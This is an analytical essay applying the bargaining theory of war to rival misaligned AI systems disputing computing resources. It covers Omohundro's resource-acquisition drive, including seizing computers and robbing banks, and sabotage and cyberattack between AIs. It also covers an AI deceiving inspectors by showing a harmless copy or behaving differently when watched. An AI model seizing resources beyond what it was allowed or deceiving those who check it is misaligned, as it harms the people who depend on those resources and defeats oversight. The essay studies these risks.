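# Would misaligned AIs fight over resources? The bargaining theory of war applied to rival AI systems

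## Why would misaligned AIs compete for resources, and why might they still prefer a deal?

The bargaining theory of war treats war as a failure of negotiation. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so two rivals who can roughly foresee how a fight would go should be able to find a division of the prize that leaves each of them better off than fighting. Most of the theory is about what could prevent them from agreeing on one. Political scientists developed it to explain wars between states. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have since applied it to AI systems, particularly to a world where several powerful systems with different goals exist at once.

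A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Several such systems could exist at once, although discussions often picture only one in conflict with humanity. Two companies could each build a powerful system with unintended goals, and there would be no reason to expect those goals to match. Both systems might then seek the same data centres and power stations, and a fight over them could destroy a great deal that people value.

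Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever machinery it runs on. This section uses words like "want" and "prefer" in that sense, without making any claim about what, if anything, an AI feels.

### Why unrelated goals lead to the same resources

Two AIs with unrelated goals could still compete for resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. His recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as it can against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors,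 so Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects it to seek both, if need be by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals share intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, which they value only as instruments for reaching those goals. For example, the chess robot and a second AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi would have no interest in each other's projects, but both could use the same processors, electricity to run them and raw materials to build more. A processor busy with chess positions is unavailable for calculating pi. In his talk, Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter, and argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

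Misaligned AIs might compete for resources even if resources were abundant. Omohundro points out that most resources are in space, which is vast, but he expects AIs to prefer getting resources early, so they can use them for longer and keep others from using them. An AI whose goal has no natural stopping point could always use more.

Some philosophers have tried to test the thesis. Gallow supposes that an agent's basic desires were picked at random, then uses decision theory to work out what instrumental rationality would recommend. The bargaining theory only needs two AIs that both want more of the same thing, so it doesn't require the thesis to hold in general.

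Instrumental convergence gives two AIs a reason to want the same resources, but they may still have no reason to fight over them. The case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a single AI with no serious rivals, which can take whatever it can reach. An AI among competitors of similar strength has to consider how they will respond, and if they already hold the accessible resources, it may lose more than it gains by taking them.

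### What a fight could consist of

A fight between AIs means any attempt to settle a dispute by force, including sabotage, cyberattack, seizure and physical destruction. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get resources that others hold. Trade is a deal, the last three are fights, and manipulation is somewhere in between. He expects AIs to defend themselves by hardening themselves physically, keeping copies of their data in different places and guarding against intrusion.

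Such a contest would waste the resources in dispute. An attacker may have to wipe or wreck machines at many sites to dislodge a well-defended rival, and a defender about to lose a data centre could erase its disks or burn out its power supply. Both sides would also spend computing time on attack and defence that could have gone to chess or to pi. The loser might survive in some form, since Omohundro thinks a beaten system would accept changes to its goals rather than be destroyed, so long as it kept some of the original ones. The amount a fight between AIs would destroy is very uncertain, but it is one of the most important numbers in the theory.

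### Fearon's puzzle

AI researchers have taken up the bargaining theory in the form Fearon gave it in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He was arguing against the view, common among historians and political scientists, that leaders wanted many or most of the wars they started. On this view, leaders weighed the costs and risks and decided that war was worth it, and nothing further needs explaining.

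Fearon thinks this misses the puzzle. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, war is inefficient after the fact (*ex post*). Whatever settlement the war produced, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided those losses. This is true even if the losses were small and one side came out well ahead. The only exception is a party that enjoys fighting for its own sake. Since both sides know in advance that they would lose something by fighting, they have a reason to look for an agreement first. An explanation of a war between rational parties has to show what prevented them from finding one.

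He illustrates the point with two people bargaining over $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each person at least $31 is better for both than fighting.

In the general case, let the prize have size 1 and let x be A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by c<sub>A</sub> and B's by c<sub>B</sub>. A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from a fight, so A prefers any deal in which x is larger than that. B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so B prefers any deal in which its share, 1 − x, is larger than that, which means x is smaller than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer a deal to a fight whenever x lies between p − c<sub>A</sub>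 and p + c<sub>B</sub>, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. Because c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are both above zero, the range always contains p, so both sides do better by dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning than by fighting.

The costs in this formula are relative to how much each party values the prize, so a party that values it little has a high cost in Fearon's sense even if the war would do it little damage.

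### The bargaining range for two AIs

Now take two misaligned AIs, A and B, that dispute 100 units of computing capacity. A would win a fight with probability 0.6. The fight would destroy a fifth of the total, and the winner would hold the 80 units that remain. Each side's war payoff, meaning what it expects to hold after a fight, is its chance of winning times what survives:

- A expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 units.
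- B expects 0.4 × 80 = 32 units.

A will prefer any deal that gives it more than 48 units to fighting. B needs more than 32, so A's share must be below 100 − 32 = 68. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units than with a fight. An even split falls inside this range even though A is stronger, because 50 units for certain is slightly better for A than a 60 percent chance at 80.

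The range is 20 units wide, which is exactly what the fight would destroy. This holds for any numbers. Someone will end up with whatever survives the fight, so the two war payoffs must add up to the surviving amount, here 48 + 32 = 80. Give each AI its war payoff out of the original 100, and 20 units are left over for the two to share. In symbols, let R be the size of the prize and d the share of it that a fight destroys. A's war payoff is p(1 − d)R and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d)R. The range runs from A's war payoff up to R minus B's war payoff, so its width is:

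R − (1 − p)(1 − d)R − p(1 − d)R = R − (1 − d)R = dR

Relative strength, p, affects where the range lies, but its width depends only on how much fighting would destroy. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the war payoffs become 72 and 8 and the range shifts to 72–92, still 20 units wide. If the chance stays at 0.6 but a fight would destroy half of everything, the range widens to 30–80. If a fight would destroy only one unit, the range narrows to 59.4–60.4. A deal still exists in that last case, but Fearon suspects that other obstacles to agreement become harder to overcome when the range is small.

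Fearon gives each side its own cost of fighting, while in this example a fight destroys part of the prize, but the two descriptions are equivalent. If a fight destroyed nothing, A would expect 60 units and B 40. The destruction reduces A's expected amount by 12 units and B's by 8, so Fearon's formula puts the ends of the bargaining range at 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 and 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68. The stronger AI has the larger expected loss because it is more likely to win the damaged prize.

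This range leaves open which deal A and B would strike. Both would save resources by not fighting, but they disagree about how to divide the savings. A would like 67 units, B would like A to have 49, and every unit one of them gains within the range comes from the other.

### What the result assumes

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions about the dispute, none of which he considers particularly strong. He had human governments in mind, so each assumption should be re-examined when the parties are AIs.

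Fearon first assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that both sides know this, even if they estimate it differently. Differing estimates can hide the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B overestimates its own at 0.7. A still expects 48 units from a fight and B now expects 56. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational parties in this position should realise that their estimates cannot both be right, and therefore that some deal is better for both than fighting. It seems reasonable to extend this to AIs that are good at reasoning about probabilities, although they might know that such a deal exists without knowing which division of the resources would achieve it.

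The next assumption is that neither side has a taste for risk, meaning that each likes half the prize for certain at least as much as a coin flip for all or nothing. A dislike of risk makes deals easier. If both AIs valued capacity by its square root, so that the first units mattered much more than the last, A would settle for about 29 units and B for about 13, and the range of acceptable deals would widen to roughly 29–87 units for A. Fearon notes that when both sides dislike risk, some deal beats fighting even if war destroys nothing. A taste for risk makes deals harder. If both AIs valued capacity by its square, so that large holdings counted disproportionately, A would hold out for about 62 units and B for about 51. Together they would demand more than the total available, so no split would satisfy both, even though fighting would be just as destructive as before.

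Fearon defends this assumption by pointing out that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and he compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler. This is plausible for heads of government but less plausible for an AI with an unintended goal. An AI that needs 70 units to complete its project, and has no use for fewer, would rationally gamble on a fight rather than accept 60.

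He also assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like, so they can choose any share inside the range. If the 100 units were useful only as a whole, A could get only 0 or 100, both of which are outside the range of 48 to 68.

Fearon also makes a broader simplification by treating each party as a single actor with a single set of interests. He sets aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer. An AI has no soldiers or citizens, so it might fit the model better than a state does. But Omohundro expects AIs to protect themselves by making copies, and expects each copy to care about its own survival because it can be surer of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the other copies' commitment. A party to the dispute could then be a population of systems whose interests mostly, but not entirely, coincide.

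Fearon also assumes that the parties are rational. He accepts that irrational leaders cause wars, but wants to know whether rational ones would. For AIs this may be the more relevant question. Omohundro argues that irrational agents are open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles, and others can profit from this. Markets and natural selection select against only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, while an AI that can inspect and modify itself has a reason to remove every weakness it can find, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources. If Omohundro is right, self-improving AIs should come to resemble the rational parties in Fearon's model more closely than governments do. But his argument is about where self-improvement eventually leads,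 and early systems could be capable of starting a fight well before they get there.

### Two explanations that fall short

There might be no court or police force able to hold two very powerful AIs to an agreement. That would explain why A *can* attack, but it would give A no motive to do so when an attack is worth 48 units and a deal could bring it 55. A common explanation for war between states, that nobody enforces the law between them, leaves out motive in the same way. Fearon quotes a version of it from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it."

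Fearon finds the same gap in a more elaborate version, in which the two sides arm themselves out of mutual fear until one attacks. If the first side foresaw that its arming would lead to war, we still need to explain why it did not prefer a bargain. If it did not foresee this, it miscalculated, and we need to explain why the two sides could not correct the mistake by talking. The lack of an enforcer does matter in disputes where one side would later gain by breaking the deal, but showing this requires a separate argument.

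Expected gains from fighting can explain why an AI would demand a change, but not why the demand would end in a fight, because a deal could leave both sides better off than fighting would. Suppose A and B each hold 20 units of capacity and another 60 are unclaimed. If A expects to end up with 48 units after a fight and B expects 32, both expect to gain. But splitting the capacity 58 to 42 would give each of them 10 more units than they expect from fighting. Whether they have reason to fight therefore depends on how a fight compares with the available deals, not with what they hold now.

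### What could stop a deal

Fearon finds three explanations that do address the puzzle:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them in order to get better terms.
- **Commitment problems.** Both sides prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it, so the other cannot rely on it.
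- **Indivisibility.** The prize allows only a few possible settlements, and none of them happens to fall inside the bargaining range.

Fearon explains war mainly by private information and commitment problems. He considers indivisibility a logically sound explanation but a less convincing one, since rivals can usually make side payments, link one issue to another or take turns.

Clifton extends this list to AGIs, meaning AI systems with general capabilities at or above the human level, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series he wrote with Martin and DiGiovanni. He adopts Fearon's idea of inefficiency and calls a conflict costly if there is some outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the one they get. He defines a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, which means it picks the action with the best average result, judged by its own goals and beliefs.

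His main addition concerns what the parties know about each other's plans. Fearon's explanations can all operate in what game theorists call an equilibrium, a situation in which each party knows the other's strategy (private information aside) and responds to it as well as it can. Clifton points out that rationality does not guarantee this. Two perfectly rational AIs can guess wrongly about what the other is going to do. His full list has six causes:

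| Cause of a costly fight | How it could arise between A and B | Among Fearon's three? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an AI cannot or will not disclose | B underestimates A's strength and holds out for a share that A refuses | Yes |
| Inability to commit to a deal | Both like a 55–45 split, but B expects A to break it later | Yes |
| Indivisible prize and no way to randomise | The capacity works only as one block, and the two cannot settle the matter by lottery | Yes |
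| A bad equilibrium, although a better one exists | Each attacks because it correctly expects the other to attack, though both would have kept a peace that both expected | No |
| Miscoordination | A binds itself to take at least 60 units while B binds itself to take at least 50 | No |
| Fear of a rival that punishes cooperation | A rules out every cooperative strategy because it suspects that B would punish one | No |

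Clifton thinks some of these causes matter much more than others. He considers it unlikely that two AIs would coordinate on an equilibrium but pick a wasteful one, and Fearon had earlier noted that the two sides could easily resolve a similar case by talking. Clifton also calls the fear of a rival that punishes cooperation implausible, and includes it only because rationality alone does not rule it out. He treats miscoordination as a main cause, alongside private information and the inability to commit. His central example is a pair of incompatible commitments, like the 60 and 50 in the table, where each side commits without knowing what the other has done.

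He presents the six causes as a complete list and describes his argument for this as informal. It starts with agents that have no private information, can use a shared lottery, and can make conditional commitments, which are binding promises to act in a given way if the other party has bound itself to do likewise. Game theorists have shown that such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful for agents without private information, they either cannot commit or cannot randomise over something indivisible. If agents may not know everything relevant, private information is another possible cause. The remaining causes cover agents that settle into a bad equilibrium when a good one exists, and agents that are not in equilibrium at all.

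The list covers only fights in which the AIs lose something they value. An AI could in principle want only to frustrate its rival, or could prefer punishing the rival forever to accepting any settlement but its favourite. There might then be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are quite unlikely. He is more concerned about milder versions, which narrow the bargaining range without eliminating it and so make it easier for any of the other causes to prevent a deal.

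## Why would hidden strength lead AIs to fight, and could they reveal it?

So far A and B have both known that A would win a fight with probability 0.6. Real rivals would rarely know their odds, because each AI would know its own software, hardware and plans much better than its rival's. They could therefore misjudge each other's strength. But they could also talk before fighting, so we need to explain why talking wouldn't correct the mistake.

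### Why ignorance alone is not enough

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon asks how two rational leaders could disagree about this, and considers three answers. Emotion could bias their estimates. The world is complicated, so analysts with the same facts could reach different conclusions. Or each side could know facts that the other doesn't. Only the last is compatible with full rationality. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it.

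Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8 and B thinks the probability is 0.5. If both are rational, they must have different information. If they shared it, they would arrive at the same estimate and could find a deal, so something must be stopping them from sharing it.

Fearon sets aside disagreements caused by complexity because they reflect limited reasoning, but they may matter more for AIs than his framework suggests. Nobody has seen two advanced AIs fight, and two systems with different training could study the same evidence and still disagree about who would win. Sharing information might not resolve their disagreement.

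Parties that agree about their relative strength could still fight. Whether a party fights also depends on how much it values the prize compared with the costs of fighting, and its rival may not know this.

### Why B might gamble on a low offer

Suppose A could be strong or weak. A strong A would win a fight with probability 0.8 and a weak A with probability 0.5. A knows which it is, but B knows only that A has a one-third chance of being strong. B therefore estimates A's chance of winning at 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. A fight still destroys 20 of the 100 units.

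B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A strong A expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 units from a fight and a weak A expects 0.5 × 80 = 40. Assume that A accepts any offer at least as good as fighting. B then has two sensible options:

- **Offer 64 units.** Both types accept, and B keeps 36.
- **Offer 40 units.** A weak A accepts, and B keeps 60. A strong A fights, and B expects 0.2 × 80 = 16. On average B gets 2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 16 = 45.3.

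An offer between 40 and 64 would give a weak A more than it needs and still lead a strong A to fight. B does better on average with the low offer, so it accepts a one-in-three chance of a fight. This choice destroys 6.7 units of capacity on average. B knows exactly how likely a fight is and thinks the better terms are worth the risk, so a fight would not mean that B had made an error.

The gamble becomes less attractive as fights become more destructive. If a fight destroys a share d of the total, B keeps 20 + 80d units with the safe offer and expects 40 + 26.7d with the low one. These are equal when d = 0.375, so B stops gambling once a fight would destroy more than 37.5 percent of the total. If a fight would destroy half, the safe offer leaves B with 60 units, while the gamble leaves it with an average of 53.3.

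B's choice also depends on its beliefs about A. With a fifth of the total at stake, B would play safe if it thought A was more than about 55 percent likely to be strong.

Fearon proves a more general version of this result, in which the side that lacks information seizes part of the prize and the other side decides whether to fight back. Seizing more brings a larger gain if the other side gives in, but it also makes the other side more likely to fight. Unless the first side's costs of fighting are too large, its best choice usually carries some risk of war.

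Making the low offer first and raising it if A refused would not solve B's problem, because a weak A that expected the higher offer would refuse the low one too. Fearon reports similar results for more elaborate forms of bargaining.

### Why A can't simply tell B how strong it is

B could ask A whether it is strong, but a weak A would say yes just as a strong one would, because passing for strong would bring it 64 units instead of 40. B therefore learns nothing from the answer and makes the same low offer as before.

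This is what Fearon means by an incentive to misrepresent. In his model, statements a side can make without giving up or risking anything don't change the risk of war, at least when the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. He notes that such statements can affect the outcome in some other kinds of bargaining, for example by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously.

Fearon finds the same problem in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia's warning was sincere, but it had little effect because Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

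A's claim to be strong would be more convincing if a weak AI would lose by making it. Passing for strong gains a weak A 24 units, so the signal would have to take more than 24 units from it. Destroying 25 units of its own capacity wouldn't work, because a strong A would lose just as much and could gain at most 20 units from a deal. It expects 64 units from war, and B would rather fight a strong A than give it more than 84.

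Sending the signal therefore has to be worse for a weak AI than for a strong one. This is true of threatening moves that might start a fight, because a strong AI has less to fear from fighting. Fearon gives troop mobilisations as an example for states. Similarly, an AI might take over some of its rival's machines and refuse to give them back. But these moves only work because they create a real risk of a fight, so they may replace one cause of conflict with another.

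Fighting can also serve as a signal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a small state may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer. An AI with several rivals could have similar reasons to turn down a good deal with one of them.

### What AIs could hide, and what they would lose by showing it

An AI could hide an algorithm that lets it do more with the same processors. It could have spare computing capacity or copies of itself in places its rival doesn't know about. It might have found a vulnerability in its rival's software and not yet used it. All of these would affect its chance of winning.

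A's goals could matter as much as its strength. Even if both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6, A will accept anything above 48 units if it is indifferent to risk, but will insist on about 62 if it has the taste for risk described earlier. B couldn't tell which kind of AI it faced by counting A's processors, so it would face the same kind of gamble as before.

Some advantages disappear when an AI reveals them. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war against B, but only because it knows of a flaw in B's software. If A proves its strength by showing B the flaw, B can fix it. A's chance of winning then falls to 0.5, and its war payoff drops from 64 units to 40.

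Other disclosures harm A in different ways. If A revealed a better algorithm, B could copy it, and if A revealed where its hidden data centres were, B could attack them. Revealing a goal doesn't reduce A's strength, but if B learns that A would settle for 48 units, it has no reason to offer 60. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this kind of exploitation in a simulated purchase where one AI agent had much better information than the other.

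Fearon's main example of a state that could not reveal its advantage is Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case think that Japan would have accepted a compromise, but Russia saw no need for one. Japan couldn't change Russia's mind by announcing that its army was good, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have been more informative, but it would also have made the plan less likely to work.

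Markets for information have a similar problem, which *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces to Kenneth Arrow. He observed that buyers want to check information before paying for it, but checking it gives them the information for free. Likewise, B would want to see A's secret weapon before making concessions, but might have no reason to make them after seeing it.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

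In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that there are limits to what a better negotiating procedure can achieve. They considered a buyer and a seller who each privately know how much a good is worth to them. The seller has a reason to overstate its value, and the buyer has a reason to understate it. Under fairly general conditions, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever trade would benefit both, as long as both take part voluntarily and nobody else subsidises the deal. To keep both sides honest, the procedure has to let some worthwhile trades fail.

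*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses this theorem to argue that more capable AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because the failures come from the parties' incentives, which better reasoning does not necessarily change. It also predicts that, as AI systems improve, their reasons for keeping secrets will become a bigger obstacle than difficulty communicating.

The example has a similar limit. Suppose a neutral mediator wants a procedure that never ends in a fight, and can learn A's strength only by asking A. The mediator can't give A more for claiming to be strong, because a weak A would make the same claim. So both types must get the same share, which must be at least 64 units or a strong A will fight. B, which doesn't know A's type, expects 0.4 × 80 = 32 units from a fight. These minimums add up to 96, so the mediator could keep the peace by giving A 66 units and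 B 34.

Now suppose a fight would destroy only a tenth of the total. A strong A would need at least 72 units and B at least 36, which adds up to 108, more than the 100 available. No procedure that relies on A's word could then guarantee peace. In general, the two minimums add up to 120(1 − d), where d is the share a fight would destroy, so they exceed 100 whenever d is below one-sixth.

The damage a fight would do therefore affects how much the choice of procedure matters. If the damage is below about 17 percent, every procedure carries some risk of a fight. Between 17 and 37.5 percent, a mediator could prevent a fight, but B would risk one if it could make a single final offer. This supports Fearon's suggestion that private information is harder to deal with when the bargaining range is small.

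### Would strong AIs choose to prove their strength?

The limit applies when A can only make claims. If A could prove its strength, the outcome might be quite different. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that the possibility of proof can be enough to produce full disclosure, through a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5, and the two AIs divide the capacity according to B's best estimate of that chance. If A says nothing, B's estimate is the average, 0.65, and A gets 65 units. An A with a chance of 0.8 would rather prove it and get 80. B then knows that a silent A has a chance of either 0.65 or 0.5, so a silent A gets only 57.5 units. An A with a chance of 0.65 now does better by proving its strength too. Only an A with a chance of 0.5 stays silent, so B can infer A's chance even when A reveals nothing.

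If this worked for AIs, private information might cause few fights between them. But the argument depends on several conditions:

- **B knows that A could prove its strength.** Otherwise A might be silent because it has no way of proving anything, and B can't treat silence as a sign of weakness.
- **Proof is cheap.** If it is expensive, an AI that is only slightly stronger than B expects may not bother.
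- **A gains from being believed.** When B makes the only offer, a strong A gets 64 units whether B believes it or not, so it won't pay even a small cost to prove its strength.
- **A can prove its strength without revealing anything else.** An inspection might also uncover a weakness that B could exploit.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines situations like the third, where a party that learns the other's private information will offer only the minimum the other would accept. It finds that in some equilibria, the party with private information is worse off if it can show evidence of it than if it can't.

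*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the fourth condition with an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's earlier work on war. Two countries dispute some territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong, or which of two places is Country 2's weak point. A sneak attack on the right place would benefit Country 1, but attacking the wrong one would do it so much harm that it won't guess. Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover the weak point, so it refuses even if its army is strong. If Country 1 thought a strong army unlikely enough to begin with, the two go to war.

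In the running example, suppose that A and B would split the savings from avoiding a fight equally once B knew how strong A was. A strong A would get its war payoff of 64 units plus half of the 20 units saved, or 74. If the inspection also let B take 15 of those units by exploiting a weakness, A would end up with 59, less than the 64 it would get by keeping its secrets and fighting. If A could prove its strength without exposing the weakness, the usual argument for unravelling would apply again, but Clifton warns that restricting what an inspection reveals may be difficult.

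Even successful unravelling can have bad results. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, analyse a game in which an AI adviser, trying to help, can publicly prove whether a defender is strong or weak. Without the adviser, an attacker that thinks both equally likely chooses a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. With the adviser, a strong defender is shown to be strong and is not attacked. The attacker then knows that any defender without such proof is weak and launches a major attack, so the defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

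Their game has no bargaining, so a weak defender can't offer concessions to avoid the attack. A weak AI that could make a deal might lose only part of its share. Still, the result shows why a weak AI might oppose developing better ways to verify strength.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that an AI could reveal its private information only if its rival had bound itself to respond in an agreed way. Each AI would submit a device, such as a computer program, that checks the other AI's device and then determines what to reveal and how to act. If both devices match the agreed plan, both AIs reveal their information and carry out the deal. If one AI's device doesn't match, the other AI withholds its information and punishes that AI.

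For instance, A could reveal its strength only if B's device guaranteed A 74 units if A was strong and 50 if A was weak, and barred B from using anything else it learned. B's device would agree to these terms only if A's device revealed the truth. If either device refused, A and B would fight. Whether strong or weak, A would get 10 units more than it would from fighting. B would expect 1/3 × 26 + 2/3 × 50 = 42 units, compared with 32 from a fight.

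DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can support any achievable outcome that gives every party, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. This includes outcomes without wasteful fighting. Their result avoids the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found because B's payment depends on a fact that A has proved, rather than on A's own report of its strength.

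The result needs strong assumptions. The AIs must be able to prove their private information and unable to fake it. They must be able to make binding promises that depend on each other's promises, and to verify that those promises are real. They must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of opponent is, and share a source of random numbers. The authors say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and commitment, and they describe their model as an ideal standard.

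Even if all the assumptions held, the AIs might not reach a peaceful outcome. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but B's original gamble is also an equilibrium in the example, since it gives everyone at least as much as a fight. B expects 45.3 units from the gamble and 42 from the deal above, so it would hold out for better terms if it could make a final offer. B could get better terms by learning A's strength and then offering each type exactly its war payoff. That would give B 1/3 × 36 + 2/3 × 60 = 52 units on average.

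There is also a technical difficulty, because two programs that each decide what to do by checking what the other will do could go on checking forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having both programs cooperate without checking in the same small share of cases, chosen by a shared random signal. A rival could exploit this slightly. By their formula, if the share is 1 percent and the largest possible payoff is 100 units, it could gain at most about 2 units by cheating.

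### Inspection by copies

An AI that shows its source code to a rival may reveal its secrets before the rival has agreed to anything. One solution would be to separate the code that governs its bargaining from the code that contains its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that AIs could inspect each other through copies.

Each AI would place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could read each other's code in full but could not act outside the box. They would work out what their owners had committed to and report only the permitted results, such as A's chance of winning. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. A could then prove to B that it had found a serious flaw in B's software without revealing the flaw.

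Human governments can't do this, because a state can't send a duplicate of its general staff to read an enemy's war plans and then make the duplicate forget them. The arrangement doesn't need a mediator to judge the dispute, but both AIs must trust the box. If A had built it, B would have reason to fear a hidden channel. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure multi-party computation as one technology that might help. It lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data.

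Even if the details stayed inside the box, the result would give B some information. If B learned that A had an unexpectedly high chance of winning, it might search its own software for flaws. A would therefore want B to commit to a deal before the result came out.

### Could AIs simulate the fight instead?

If copies can inspect each other, they could also simulate the fight and divide the resources according to the result, without destroying anything. This idea came up in a forum discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post about cooperation between AIs that can inspect each other's code.

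One participant argued that sufficiently rational AIs would never go to war, because they could simulate the war, or fight over 1 percent of the universe, and agree in advance to treat the result as binding. Another participant, who had read Fearon, doubted that this avoided the problem, because AIs that knew too little about each other to reach a deal might also know too little to agree on how to exchange information.

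The running example gives some support to both. If a simulation reveals A's true chance of winning and the AIs divide the capacity in that proportion, a strong A gets 80 units and a weak A gets 50. Either type of A does better than by fighting. B expects 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 50 = 40 units, which is more than the 32 it expects from a fight but less than the 45.3 it could expect from gambling on a low offer.

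| Procedure | Strong A expects | Weak A expects | B expects | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B offers 64 units | 64 | 64 | 36 | None |
| B offers 40 units | 64 | 40 | 45.3 | One in three |
| They simulate the fight and divide the capacity by the odds | 80 | 50 | 40 | None |
| They simulate the fight and B offers A its war payoff | 64 | 40 | 52 | None |

A and B could each prefer some kind of simulation to a fight and still disagree about what should happen afterwards. A strong A would want to divide the capacity according to each side's odds of winning, while B would want to learn A's strength and then set the terms. A weak A would prefer no simulation if it thought it could pass for strong. So the AIs would still have to bargain, but over the procedure.

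A simulation also needs accurate inputs. An AI could exaggerate its forces, as an army might by parading wooden missiles. Or it could leave out its best weapon, in which case the simulation would underestimate its strength and the AI might do better by rejecting the result and fighting.

A small real fight would be harder to fake. If it involved only one of the 100 units and destroyed a fifth of it, the direct loss would be 0.2 units. But A would have to use its secret methods to show how strong it was, and B could then prepare for them. If A held them back, B would learn little. Small fights are therefore most useful for measuring advantages that still work after a rival has seen them, such as having more machines.

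Settling a dispute by a simulation or a small fight also depends on the AIs being able to make binding promises, because the loser could otherwise start the full-scale fight anyway.

### What could stop AIs from proving what they know?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned numerical values. An AI could give a rival all of these numbers, and the rival might still be unable to tell what the AI wanted or had committed to. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained AIs would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. The developers of misaligned AIs at competing companies might not have done so. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code or strategies may be impractical.

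An AI would also have to prove that the system it showed was the one it was using. A could present a harmless copy and keep a different version in control of its machines. Or the copy could recognise an inspection and behave differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this by hiding from their programs whether another program is simulating them.

Even a perfect inspection of A's code would not show how many copies A was running or how much spare capacity it had. B would also need to check physical facts, and A could prove that a data centre exists more easily than it could prove that it has no others. This matters because a weak AI benefits from seeming to have more capacity than it does, while a strong AI may want to keep some of its capacity secret for an attack.

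Some AIs may be too complex to inspect in practice. The post that began the forum discussion assumes that an AI can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing a complicated AI civilisation is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations. The parties might decide that reducing the remaining uncertainty wasn't worth the resources.

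An imperfect test of strength could make a fight more likely. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A is strong. B then makes the safe offer of 64 units, and there is no fight. Now suppose B gets a test of A's strength that is right 70 percent of the time. If the test indicates that A is weak, B's estimate of the chance that A is strong falls to 39 percent, and B switches to the low offer. Overall, the test raises the chance of a fight from zero to 18 percent. B would still want to use it, because it raises B's expected share from 36 units to about 39. A perfect test would remove the risk entirely, but AIs may have to go through a period when only imperfect tests exist.

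Clifton similarly argues that, more generally, small improvements in disclosure could increase conflict even if perfect disclosure would prevent it. Markets for information face related difficulties today. *Conditional Recall* notes that even confidentiality agreements designed for negotiations run by AI have trouble preventing leaks and ensuring that everyone complies.

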